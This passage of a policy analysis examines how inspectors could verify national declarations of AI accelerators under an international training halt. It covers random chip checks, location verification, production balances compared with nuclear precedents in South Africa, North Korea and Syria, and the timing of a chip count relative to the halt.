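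Because an H100 server normally holds eight GPUs, inspectors can save work by checking every chip in each server they open. Opening 300 of the site's 12,500 servers would take 2,400 readings. If 125 chips were missing, each from a different server, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If a violator had emptied whole servers instead, the same 125 chips would come from only about 16 servers, and the chance would fall to about a third. Inspectors should plan for whole servers being emptied and open more than 300.

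The same formula applies to the whole world. If 20 million declared chips were each as fast as an H100, inspectors would need these numbers of checks to detect the chips for a one-year run at the training limit:

| Training limit | Missing chips | Checks worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | about 750 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | about 75,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | about 735,000 |

This is much better than any estimate of the total could be. At the highest limit, 750 random checks would probably reveal that 80,000 declared chips were missing, even if the violator had taken a few hundred from each of 200 data centers. The parties would also want assurance about each other separately. If a state declared 2 million such chips, only about 75 checks would probably reveal the same shortfall, because the missing chips would make up a larger share of its list.

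The formula assumes that inspectors recognize a false chip whenever they see one. If an empty casing fooled them half the time, they would need about twice as many checks. The formula also treats every missing chip as suspicious, although some will be missing for innocent reasons. If clerks had entered the wrong rack for 100 of a site's 100,000 chips, 2,950 checks would turn up about three of those errors. The operator needs a short period, perhaps a day, to find the chips. If the operator fails, inspectors should enlarge the sample before anyone accuses a government of cheating.

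### From the floor to the list

Chips that nobody declared cannot appear in a sample from the declaration. To find them in a declared building, inspectors choose racks at random, read the serial numbers of the chips there and look them up in the declaration. If a site declares 100,000 chips but has 101,000 in its racks, about 300 readings give a 95% chance of finding an undeclared one.

The two kinds of check complement each other. Suppose a dealer smuggled 1,000 GPUs from a data center in Malaysia to one in Shanghai, and the Malaysian owner still declares them. Inspectors sampling from the Malaysian list would find that the GPUs were missing, and sampling from the racks in Shanghai would let them find where the GPUs had gone.

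Choosing racks at random works only if inspectors know about all the racks. Baker describes several ways an operator could hide chips at a declared site, with a countermeasure for each:

- Undeclared chips may run among declared ones in an ordinary server room. Inspectors count the chips in the room and read a selection of their numbers.
- The operator may keep them in an area that supposedly has no computers, such as an office or storeroom. Inspectors walk through these areas and can leave cameras there.
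- A secret room may not appear on the plans. Inspectors compare the building with its declared design and watch for construction.
- Staff may move chips from room to room ahead of the inspectors. A second team at the exits checks whatever leaves.

A storage company could also claim that it had just shipped every chip the inspectors asked to see. To prevent this, Baker proposes a minimum holding period between receiving chips and sending them on, so that a selected chip should still be there. Between visits, cameras and seals can show whether anyone has opened a rack. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. None of these methods covers undeclared buildings, which require other kinds of evidence.

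### Checking locations from a distance

An inspector's count is out of date as soon as someone moves a chip. Location verification would allow more frequent checks of where chips are. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it and replies, and the server measures the delay. The method relies on signals being unable to travel faster than light, as Reuters explains.

Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a valid reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,200 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometers. It could be in Malaysia, Singapore or Sumatra, but not in Shanghai, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, though Tim Fist of the think tank IFP expects this to show only which country a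 chip is in.

An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot speed the reply up to make it look closer. The best way to cheat is to extract the chip's private key and install it in a small device near the server, so that the device answers for a chip on another continent. Scher and Thiergart therefore regard the key as the main weakness. In 2024, they estimated that new chips that protect the key well enough were at least two years away. They thought a separate secure processor, sealed with an existing chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Inspectors would have to install it in person, so they would still need to visit every chip at least once.

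The method also fails when a chip doesn't respond. Boxed chips have no power, many military systems have no internet connection, and owners can refuse the software update. Scher and colleagues therefore consider tracking through firmware (the software built into a device) to be a supplement that works mainly against smugglers and private owners. A sensible rule would be to count each unresponsive chip as unverified until an inspector has seen it. The method could miss short moves too, since a truck could take chips from a declared site in Johor to a warehouse in Singapore without changing the delay enough to notice.

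The US debate about chip smuggling has produced conflicting statements on whether tracking chips is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s. By December, Nvidia had announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, as Lau and colleagues report. Software that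 helps a cooperative company find stolen chips may be feasible now, but that doesn't show it would withstand a government with laboratories and physical access to the chips.

Nvidia has also called secret backdoors, which are hidden ways to access or control a chip, dangerous vulnerabilities, according to Taipei Times (2025). A location check doesn't need to be able to read a customer's data or switch off a chip, and outside experts could examine its code. The concern is still understandable, because the draft by Scher and colleagues lists remote deactivation among the methods inspectors might later use. Negotiators could keep the two functions separate so that an owner can accept location checks without accepting remote deactivation.

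Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports another objection, that foreign customers will avoid American chips if they come with tracking. This is a serious problem if only one country requires tracking. Under a worldwide halt, buyers would gain less by switching to Chinese chips, because those would need equivalent checks.

### Cost, trade secrets and military sites

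Data-center operators will object to interruptions. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI chips would cost no more than nuclear inspections, to within a factor of ten. The calculations assume that each check disturbs 100 chips. If each disturbance lasted an hour, 2,950 checks at a site with 100,000 chips would use up 295,000 chip-hours, or about three hours of the site's output. At two minutes per chip, ten inspectors could finish those checks in just over a working day. They would need about 11 working days for 25,900 checks. For comparison, the IAEA says that a stocktake at a large nuclear facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days.

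Lower training limits would require more checks. Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year during stocktakes. The 75,000 checks for a limit of 10^25 FLOP would be about half that number, and the 735,000 for a limit of 10^24 FLOP would be about five times as many. A low cut-off for declarations could also produce more than 10,000 sites, while the IAEA carries out only about 2,900 inspections a year. Inspectors would then have to choose sites at random as well, and visit the large ones more often.

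Companies also worry about trade secrets. A full declaration would reveal how many chips a laboratory has, which types it prefers and where it is expanding. Inspectors walking between the racks could also learn how it connects its servers. But counting chips is much less intrusive than checking what they are doing, because it requires no access to software, AI models or customers' data. To limit leaks, inspectors can use their own simple readers and leave their phones at the door.

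Much of the list can also stay secret until inspectors need it. The operator would file the serial numbers openly and each address in encrypted form, together with a short code calculated from the address. When inspectors draw a chip, the operator reveals that one address, and inspectors use the code to confirm that the operator hasn't changed it since the filing. Analysts could match all the serial numbers without learning where most of the chips are. This protects the secrets in the filing, but a spy on the inspection team could still learn others during a visit. Baker points out that states accepted this risk in nuclear arms control agreements, which often gave inspectors physical access to sensitive sites.

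Military sites are the hardest case, because a government can always claim that entry would endanger national security. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under START I, a classified agreement covered the exchange of coordinates and site diagrams. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive data centers. For sites without an internet connection, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests periodic audits as an alternative to location signals.

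A military exemption from declaring chips would be more dangerous than limits on entry. If a government declares 30,000 H100s at a base but lets nobody in, inspectors can still compare the serial numbers with the suppliers' lists and treat all 30,000 chips as unverified. That gap would be tolerable under a limit of 10^27 FLOP if the other gaps were small, because reaching the limit in a year would take 80,000 H100s. Reaching a limit of 10^25 FLOP in a year would take only 800, so the government would have to let inspectors verify almost all the chips, move them to a site that inspectors can enter, or switch them off under seal.

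## Testing whether the declarations are complete

Inspectors can confirm every entry in a declaration and still not know whether an undeclared building full of chips exists. To test completeness, they have to compare the declared stock with an independent figure for how many chips the factories made. Public estimates of that figure could be wrong by millions of H100-equivalents. Company records accurate to 0.1% would reduce the error to about 20,000, which is small enough for a training limit of 10^27 FLOP but much too large for a limit of 10^25 or 10^24.

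### Why site visits are not enough

Random checks reach only declared buildings, no matter how many checks inspectors make. Suppose two governments each declare 2 million H100s. One has declared everything, while the other has 200,000 more at undeclared sites. Inspectors would get the same results in both countries.

According to Baker, the original system for checking that states weren't building nuclear weapons focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the system considerably. Baker knows of no major failure under the strongest version, although an unnoticed failure wouldn't appear in the record. Inspectors rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

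### The production balance

The alternative is to start from the factories:

unaccounted stock = chips made − chips declared − chips shown to be destroyed

In a worldwide balance, imports, exports and smuggling cancel out, so a chip is unaccounted for only if nobody declares it. A balance for a single country would have to add imports and subtract exports, and customs records of both are poor.

Each of the three terms has an error. If the errors are unrelated, they combine like this:

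error of the result = √(error made² + error declared² + error destroyed²)

The largest error accounts for most of the total uncertainty. In the example below, factories made 20 million H100-equivalents, holders declared 19.5 million, and inspectors accepted proof that 300,000 no longer exist. All the errors are 90% ranges.

| Term | H100e | Error with public estimates | Error with company records |
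|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 20,000,000 | ±2,600,000 | ±20,000 |
| Declared | 19,500,000 | ±10,000 | ±10,000 |
| Shown to be destroyed | 300,000 | ±10,000 | ±10,000 |
| Unaccounted | 200,000 | ±2,600,000 | ±24,500 |

The 13% public error is the optimistic figure from the discussion of sales estimates and assumes that many of the mistakes cancel out. The error for declared chips is realistic if inspectors make about 5,800 random checks worldwide and find every chip they ask for. The error for destroyed chips depends on how strictly inspectors treat old paperwork.

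Based on public estimates, the unaccounted stock could be anywhere from zero to 2.8 million accelerators. In a year, 2.8 million accelerators could perform 3.5 × 10^28 operations, enough for 35 training runs at the highest proposed limit. Better site inspections would hardly narrow this range, because the error would still be 2.6 million even if inspectors knew the declared and destroyed stock exactly.

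With company records, the estimated gap is about 175,000 to 225,000 chips. Inspectors would then know that the gap is real and more than twice what is safe under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but they still wouldn't know whether the missing chips work or were broken and thrown away without a record.

The table below compares the error in the production figure alone with the number of chips needed for a one-year run at each limit.

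| Training limit (FLOP) | Chips needed | Error of 2.6 million | Error of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 33 times as many | a quarter |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 325 times | 2.5 times |
| 10^25 | 800 | 3,250 times | 25 times |
| 10^24 | 80 | 32,500 times | 250 times |

An error of 20,000 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 2.5 × 10^26 operations a year, half of what xAI used for Grok 4. So even records of this quality could only rule out a training run at the highest limit, not a smaller but still serious one.

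#### When to raise the alarm

Inspectors also have to decide how large a gap should raise the alarm. The calculated gap will rarely be zero, even if holders have declared everything. With a combined error of 24,500, inspectors who raised the alarm at any gap above 24,500 would do so wrongly about 5% of the time when the declarations were complete. But a hidden stock of 24,500 would set off the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it, the hidden stock would have to be twice as large, or 49,000.

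The smallest undeclared stock that inspectors would reliably notice is below 80,000 chips, so the test works for a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but the margin is thin. On the MIRI draft's more generous assumptions about chip speed, 32,000 chips are enough for such a run, and inspectors would often miss a stock of that size. The margin also shrinks as the world's total grows. If the world now has 40 million H100-equivalents, records accurate to 0.1% have an error of 40,000, and the smallest stock that inspectors would reliably notice rises to about 85,000. A count in late 2026 would therefore need better records than one a year earlier to support the same limit.

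The calculation also assumes that the errors are unrelated. If all three errors in the original example were in the same direction, they would add up to 40,000.

### Which records would be needed

Nobody outside the companies has tested whether their records are accurate to 0.1%. Outside estimates that agree to within a few percent are far too imprecise to check this, so inspectors would need the records themselves, preferably with one entry per chip.

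| Source | Records needed | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Wafers started, working chips on each, packages finished and rejected | Rejects and engineering samples |
| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks shipped, by customer and date | Stacks that customers have stored |
| Other packaging and testing companies | Units received, passed, failed and sent on | Units in transit between companies |
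| Nvidia and other designers | Serial numbers shipped, in stock and returned | Written-off stock and older models |
| Chinese factories | All of the above, with machine logs and purchases of materials | No independent second ledger |

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are typically 300 millimeters across, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100, and the share of them that work is called the yield. If inspectors knew that TSMC had processed 100,000 wafers but were wrong about the yield by one percentage point, their count would be off by 60,000 processors. They should start with finished packages that passed their final test, and use wafers only as a rough check.

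Packages and memory also set a tighter limit than wafers do, because the largest designers use most of the supply of both, but how much tighter is uncertain. Epoch AI has estimated the four largest designers' share of advanced packaging in 2025 at more than 90%, while its component database gives 87%, and a difference of three percentage points amounts to more than 300,000 H100-equivalents. The limit is also looser for chips made later in 2025, because TSMC added packaging capacity during the year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

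Accurate ledgers can still fail to balance if they close on different dates. In the last quarter of 2025, over 30,000 H100-equivalents reached buyers each day. If the factory closed its books one day later than the designers, that day's production alone would exceed the whole error of 20,000. Analysts could trace the gap to specific chips if the declarations listed serial numbers, but totals alone would leave it unexplained.

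To check chip declarations against memory shipment records, inspectors also need to know how much memory customers have in storage. Samsung's shipments to China, for example, limit how many chips Huawei could have made but don't show how many it did make. Inspectors would have to count the memory stacks in storage and add those in the declared chips. If the total fell short of Samsung's shipments, either memory or chips built with it would be missing.

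#### China's own factories

Chinese-made chips are a small part of the world stock but could contribute most of the error. Huawei and Cambricon had sold about 745,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Suppose inspectors know all other companies' production to within 0.1%, or about 19,000 H100-equivalents, but Chinese production only to within 5%, or 37,000. The combined production error is then about 42,000, more than double the target. Public estimates of Chinese production differ by much more than 5%.

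The state may be able to influence every company in the Chinese supply chain, so inspectors would want evidence that is harder to alter later, such as lithography machine logs, deliveries of foreign materials, electricity use and the service records of equipment makers abroad. From these they could calculate how many wafers a plant could have processed. This gives only an upper limit on the number of accelerators it made, and the limit will be well above the true number if the plant also makes phone processors.

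Inspectors can also test the declarations without trusting any production ledger, because manufacturers and repair shops regularly handle chips for reasons unrelated to a treaty. Suppose these businesses supplied the serial numbers of 10,000 accelerators that owners had sent in for repair over the past year, and 50 were missing from the declarations. That would suggest that about 0.5% of the stock was undeclared, or 100,000 H100-equivalents, give or take 23,000. The estimate would be too low if owners of undeclared chips avoided official repairs, as many surely would, so the test is more useful for catching careless omissions than deliberate ones.

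### How inspectors tested earlier declarations

Nuclear inspectors have used the same kind of subtraction for decades. They call the result material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely zero, because scales are imperfect and material sticks in pipes. Inspectors compare it with a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear weapon. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The equivalent for chips is the number needed for a forbidden training run.

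Large nuclear plants present the same difficulty as a world chip count. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error can be as large as 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors can't rely on the balance alone, so they also need cameras, seals and frequent measurements.

#### South Africa

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. In October, it gave the IAEA its first declaration, which described its nuclear material as of September 30. According to a speaker's recollection published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, the country had melted down its bombs and put hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium in a safe. Inspectors could measure what was there, but to find out whether anything was missing, they had to know how much the enrichment plants had produced.

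The IAEA sent a special team to check whether South Africa's declaration was complete. An enrichment plant takes in uranium and separates it into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste, depleted uranium, with less. The uranium-235 in the two outputs, plus losses, should equal the amount that went in. If the plant had made more weapons material than South Africa declared, the declared outputs and losses would add up to less uranium-235 than went in.

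Some uranium did appear to be missing. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) explains that the plant had measured its valuable enriched uranium carefully but had no formal system for checking measurements of the depleted uranium, which was a major part of the balance. Managers had also been unwilling to stop production so that staff could drain equipment and measure its contents. South Africa handed over its own yearly figures for unaccounted material, but the team considered them too uncertain to use.

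The team also checked the declared production against records of electricity use, equipment running hours, and material entering and leaving the plant. South Africa had to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s because nobody had destroyed them. In September 1992, the team reported that it had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

Six months later, the president announced that South Africa had once had nuclear weapons. It had completed six and made the uranium core for a seventh. The announcement didn't contradict the uranium balance, because the material from the weapons had been in the declaration from the beginning. But it showed how little inspectors can learn from a visit when they don't know what they are looking at. The team had visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert in 1992 and described a shed with a concrete ramp. The site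 also had two shafts that South Africa had dug in the 1970s for nuclear tests.

By September 1993, after four more visits and a closer look at thousands of records, the team had explained most of the discrepancy at the plant that made the weapons material. It also calculated how much the plant could have produced, and the result was consistent with the declaration. The discrepancy at a second plant was still unresolved. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team's work took place alongside 22 inspection missions, with more than 150 inspections of individual sites. South Africa had also destroyed most of its weapons program's classified documents, and no records existed of how much natural and depleted uranium the program had received, because staff had regarded the uranium as ordinary metal.

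Chip companies may be just as careless about failed packages, test samples and written-off stock, which matter as much in a material balance as the chips sold.

#### North Korea

In May 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and waste that it presented from that work. The composition of plutonium depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and waste from the same batch should match the plutonium. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium didn't fit the declared history of the fuel, and the waste didn't match the plutonium.

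Inspectors therefore had strong evidence that the declaration was wrong, but they couldn't say by how much. The IAEA told North Korea that it couldn't exclude additional plutonium, whether "grams or kilograms". A few grams would have had little military importance, but 8 kilograms would have been a significant quantity.

To settle the question, the IAEA asked to examine two sites that it believed were connected with nuclear waste. Inspectors had briefly seen the above-ground part of a building at one of them, but later information indicated that it also had an underground floor. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from another country. In April 1993, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and concluded that it could not verify where all the nuclear material was.

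An AI agreement could face both objections. If inspectors may use only what a government tells them, they can't follow up a tip about an undeclared data center. The parties would have to agree beforehand that inspectors may use outside information and that military status doesn't exempt a site.

#### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014. Yet the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) concludes that, after more than 12 years, the declaration still "cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

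Bashar al-Assad's government amended Syria's chemical weapons declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). By May 2026, OPCW staff had resolved only seven of the 26 issues they had reported since 2014. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

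Most of the progress came after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors in. Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been part of the program. Its staff had visited more than 20 by May 2026, when they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. Even a cooperative government had trouble controlling what remained. The army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location in the Aleppo area.

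In June, Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to the declaration it had inherited, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, but the OPCW's director-general still said in October that finding the remaining weapons was urgent, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. In early November, a team identified more equipment probably connected with the program, according to the state news agency SANA's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*.

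Inspectors knew for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but knowing this didn't lead them to the missing weapons. Syria's 20 amendments also show that a declaration can be corrected often and still be far from complete. A production balance would make corrections to a chip declaration easier to judge. If a government added 50,000 missing chips, the worldwide gap between chips produced and chips declared should shrink by 50,000. If the gap didn't shrink, the chips were either already in someone else's declaration or missing from the production records.

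### Where the comparison fails

In some respects, chips are easier to account for than uranium. Inspectors can count them individually, without weighing or chemical analysis, and most have serial numbers. More than half of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old, while the South African records covered 15 years. Only a few companies make the essential parts, and outside China they have little reason to hide each other's mistakes.

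But inspectors would have less physical evidence than nuclear inspectors had in North Korea. The samples taken there showed that the country's account of its past was wrong, even though the government had chosen what to present. An accelerator contains no comparable trace of how many others the factory made, so if the ledgers are false or missing, inspectors could only partly reconstruct production from the chips, using gaps in the serial numbers.

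South Africa also had a single state corporation that produced and stored the enriched uranium, and the corporation cooperated. Chip inspectors would deal with thousands of private owners in many countries, and the chips move whenever somebody sells a server or closes a data center. South Africa had abandoned its weapons before inspectors arrived and wanted the world to believe that it had. A government that joined a halt reluctantly might give inspectors much less help.

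The significant quantity for plutonium has stayed the same for decades, but the tolerance for missing chips shrinks as algorithms improve. A balance that was good enough when the halt began could therefore be inadequate two years later, even if no chips had moved. Inspectors would have to keep reducing the error by going back over old records, as the team in South Africa did.

### What a search from outside can add

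A balance can show that chips are missing, but not where they are. To find them, investigators need satellite images, electricity data, purchase records and people who are willing to talk. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded in July 2026 that investigators using such methods could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but that the chances fall sharply for smaller sites.

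The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The larger sites stand out because of their cooling equipment. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A 10-megawatt data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, so a row of cooling towers next to it is unusual for a building of that size.

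Electricity records can support the images but are seldom enough to identify a site on their own. A power company can see a constant demand of 10 megawatts, but factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency miners can also use that much. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. In many countries, inspectors would also need the government's help to get the records. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace to them.

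#### Combining the search with the balance

The detection limit is most useful together with the production balance. If investigators could be sure of finding every site with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, one undiscovered site could perform at most about 1.25 × 10^26 operations in a year. What this is worth depends on the training limit:

- **10^27 FLOP:** one undiscovered site would be too small for a violation within a year. At least eight would have to work together.
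- **10^26 FLOP:** about 8,000 chips are enough, so the search stops just short of what inspectors need.
- **10^25 FLOP or less:** a site with a few hundred chips, or with fewer than a hundred at the lowest limit, could be enough, and the search would probably miss it.

The search therefore helps most at the same limit as the production balance. At the lower limits, the two methods can't detect the quantities that matter, even when used together.

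Random visits to possible sites would add some assurance. Suppose inspectors had a list of 30,000 data centers and other candidate buildings and visited 3,000 of them, about as many inspections as the IAEA carries out in a year. If they found no undeclared chips, they could be 95% confident that at most 28 buildings on the list contained any. At an average of 1,000 H100-equivalents each, those buildings could hold 28,000 in total, which is acceptable under a limit of 10^27 FLOP. However, this estimate would not cover buildings missing from the list.

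#### The chips nobody has traced

Koopmanschap and Barten's rough bound of about a million untraced H100-equivalents is still the best public answer to how many chips could be at undiscovered sites. It is an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate, because the untraced chips probably belong to many small companies that nobody has asked about them.

A million untraced chips would still fill 100 sites at the detection limit, or many more smaller ones. Investigators could trace the chips faster through sales records than through satellite images, because a supplier can name the first buyer of thousands of chips at once.

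Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they have little evidence. Their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis of public images. That analysis shows that investigators can find sites of that size, but more thorough searches might find smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. But the figure also assumes that no one is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they describe this part of their study as under-investigated. A site at the upper end of that range could exceed even a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year.

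They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's searches. If each government searched its own territory and reported finding nothing, the other would have to judge how hard it had looked. Foreign inspectors would need the right to choose some sites and to arrive before anyone could empty them.

People may be the best source of information about smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well and point out that other agreements have used them. A hidden data center needs technicians, suppliers and somebody to pay the bills, any of whom might report it in return for money and protection. But a smaller site needs fewer of these people, so this method too is less likely to find it. Even after a tip, inspectors need to get into the building. Otherwise they will be in the position the IAEA was in at the second North Korean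 site, with good reason to suspect a violation but no way to measure it.

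## Whether to halt before the count is finished

A count of the world's accelerators goes out of date while inspectors are making it. At the current rate of growth, a count that takes half a year would miss more than a third of the chips that exist when it ends. The parties can limit the gap by setting a cut-off date, freezing shipments and registering new chips at the factory. They would still have to decide whether training stops before the count, after it, or in stages during it.

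### What a slow count misses

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Fierce Network reports that Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $16.7 billion to $21.7 billion in a single quarter, so deliveries are unlikely to fall soon.

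If the stock grows as fast as sales, the number of chips that a count misses is:

chips missed = stock at the start × (2.5^(days/365) − 1)

| Stock when the count begins | Added in 90 days | Added in 120 days | Added in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e (end of 2025) | 5.1 million | 7.0 million | 11.4 million |
| 40 million H100e (projection for September 2026) | 10.1 million | 14.1 million | 22.9 million |

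The first row may be too low. The chips that Epoch AI lists for the third quarter of 2025 total about 3.9 million H100-equivalents, and at 2.5-fold growth the first half of 2026 would have added 14 million. Even if sales had levelled off at 5 million a quarter, 180 days would have added 10 million.

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, four days of shipments come to about 80,000, the entire tolerance for a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

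### Holding the stock still

With a cut-off date, every holder reports what it had on the same day. Inspectors who arrive later work backward:

chips on the cut-off date = chips found today − arrivals since + departures since

Inspectors might find 104,000 chips at a data center 60 days after the cut-off, with delivery notes showing that 6,000 arrived and 2,000 left in between. The site should then have held 100,000 chips on the cut-off date. The longer inspectors wait, the more they depend on delivery notes.

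The count should record who held which chips on a date that has already passed when negotiators announce it. Holders who know the date in advance can sell or move chips before it arrives. If the date has passed, holders who want to hide chips would have to alter records that their suppliers and customers also have.

A cut-off date near the end of the suppliers' accounting periods also helps. Nvidia closed a fiscal quarter on October 26, 2025, and Broadcom closed one on November 2. Epoch AI converts such periods to calendar quarters by assuming that sales were constant within each period, which is fine for statistics but not for a baseline. With a cut-off at the end of October, both companies would have to reconstruct only a few days of shipments, compared with about two months for a cut-off on December 31. Some corrections will arrive late whatever the date. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records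 the large cut in its Trainium2 estimate on March 23, 2026, nearly three months after the end of the year the estimate covered.

#### The freeze

A freeze on shipments keeps finished chips at the factory or in the designer's warehouse. Factories could continue working and store their output under seal. The 5.1 million H100-equivalents that would otherwise ship in 90 days are about 2 million chips, at 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, a manageable number to store and guard.

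A freeze on moving chips between existing sites is harder to enforce, because chips can leave from thousands of buildings. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires notice and approval for each move, except for emergency moves, which a government has to report as soon as it can. During a short count, a simple ban with exceptions for repairs would be easier to check.

The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972 with the SALT I agreement, which froze their numbers of strategic missile launchers. Each side could watch the other's launchers by satellite, but nobody can watch boxed accelerators that way, so a chip freeze needs inspectors at the factory gates.

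The freeze would be expensive. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, so a 90-day freeze could disrupt projects with almost $250 billion in planned spending over that period. CRN reports that Broadcom and two finance companies plan more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. If each gigawatt provides 1.4 million H100-equivalents, as Anthropic's TPU order suggests, the plan would provide more than 28 million, which exceeds the world's stock at the end of 2025. Buyers and lenders with this much at stake would press for exemptions, and each exemption would let more chips move during the count.

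Governments should also impose the freeze on the day they announce it, so that buyers can't stockpile accelerators beforehand, as Chinese companies reportedly did with memory chips.

#### Tracking new chips

The freeze can end once inspectors can track every new chip from its final test to a declared site, because the stock could then grow without making the count inaccurate.

Millions of H100-equivalents would be half finished when the freeze began, since memory and packaging go into a chip two to three months before it reaches a buyer. Inspectors would have to register these chips as they came off the line, which takes time to set up. Freezing shipments for a few months should give them enough time at the large plants outside China, if the companies cooperate. Chinese plants could take longer, and their output would have to stay under seal until inspectors had access.

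### Counting before the halt

The best argument for counting first is that a hidden reserve of chips becomes more valuable once everyone else has stopped training. A government with 200,000 undeclared H100-equivalents would have about an eighth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, which would give it no lead while others were still training. After a halt, those chips could be the only ones doing frontier training, and in a year they could complete five runs the size of Grok 4. A government with a hidden reserve therefore has more reason to sign a halt agreement than one without.

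Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and warn that this suspicion could undermine the whole agreement. If the parties count first, each can find out how many chips are unaccounted for before it halts training. If the gap is too large, it can withdraw without having stopped its own work. The naval powers did something similar in 1922. They provided inventories of their capital ships, and the Washington Naval Treaty listed by name the ones they would scrap.

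But a battleship is hard to hide, and counting ships took far less time than counting accelerators would. The training that the halt is meant to stop would continue during the count. Colossus 2, the largest known data center, could perform about 9 × 10^27 operations in 180 days, enough for nine runs at the highest proposed limit. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest site would have 1.8 times as much computing power by the end of a 180-day count.

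The parties would also have to agree on when the count is good enough. They could set a reachable standard for a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but not for 10^25 FLOP or less. If they insisted on finishing the count before a halt at these lower limits, the halt would never begin.

### Halting before the count

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite order. Its ban on large training runs has no grace period, while the parties get 120 days to find and list their chips. Scher and colleagues give several reasons for not waiting:

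- Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a delay could last too long without anyone noticing.
- If someone trains a dangerous model in the meantime, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive inspections.
- Large secret state facilities probably didn't exist when the draft appeared in 2025, but governments may build them once they see what advanced AI means for their power.

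An early halt also partly addresses the fear of a hidden reserve of accelerators. If few governments have prepared one, the rest would have less time to do so.

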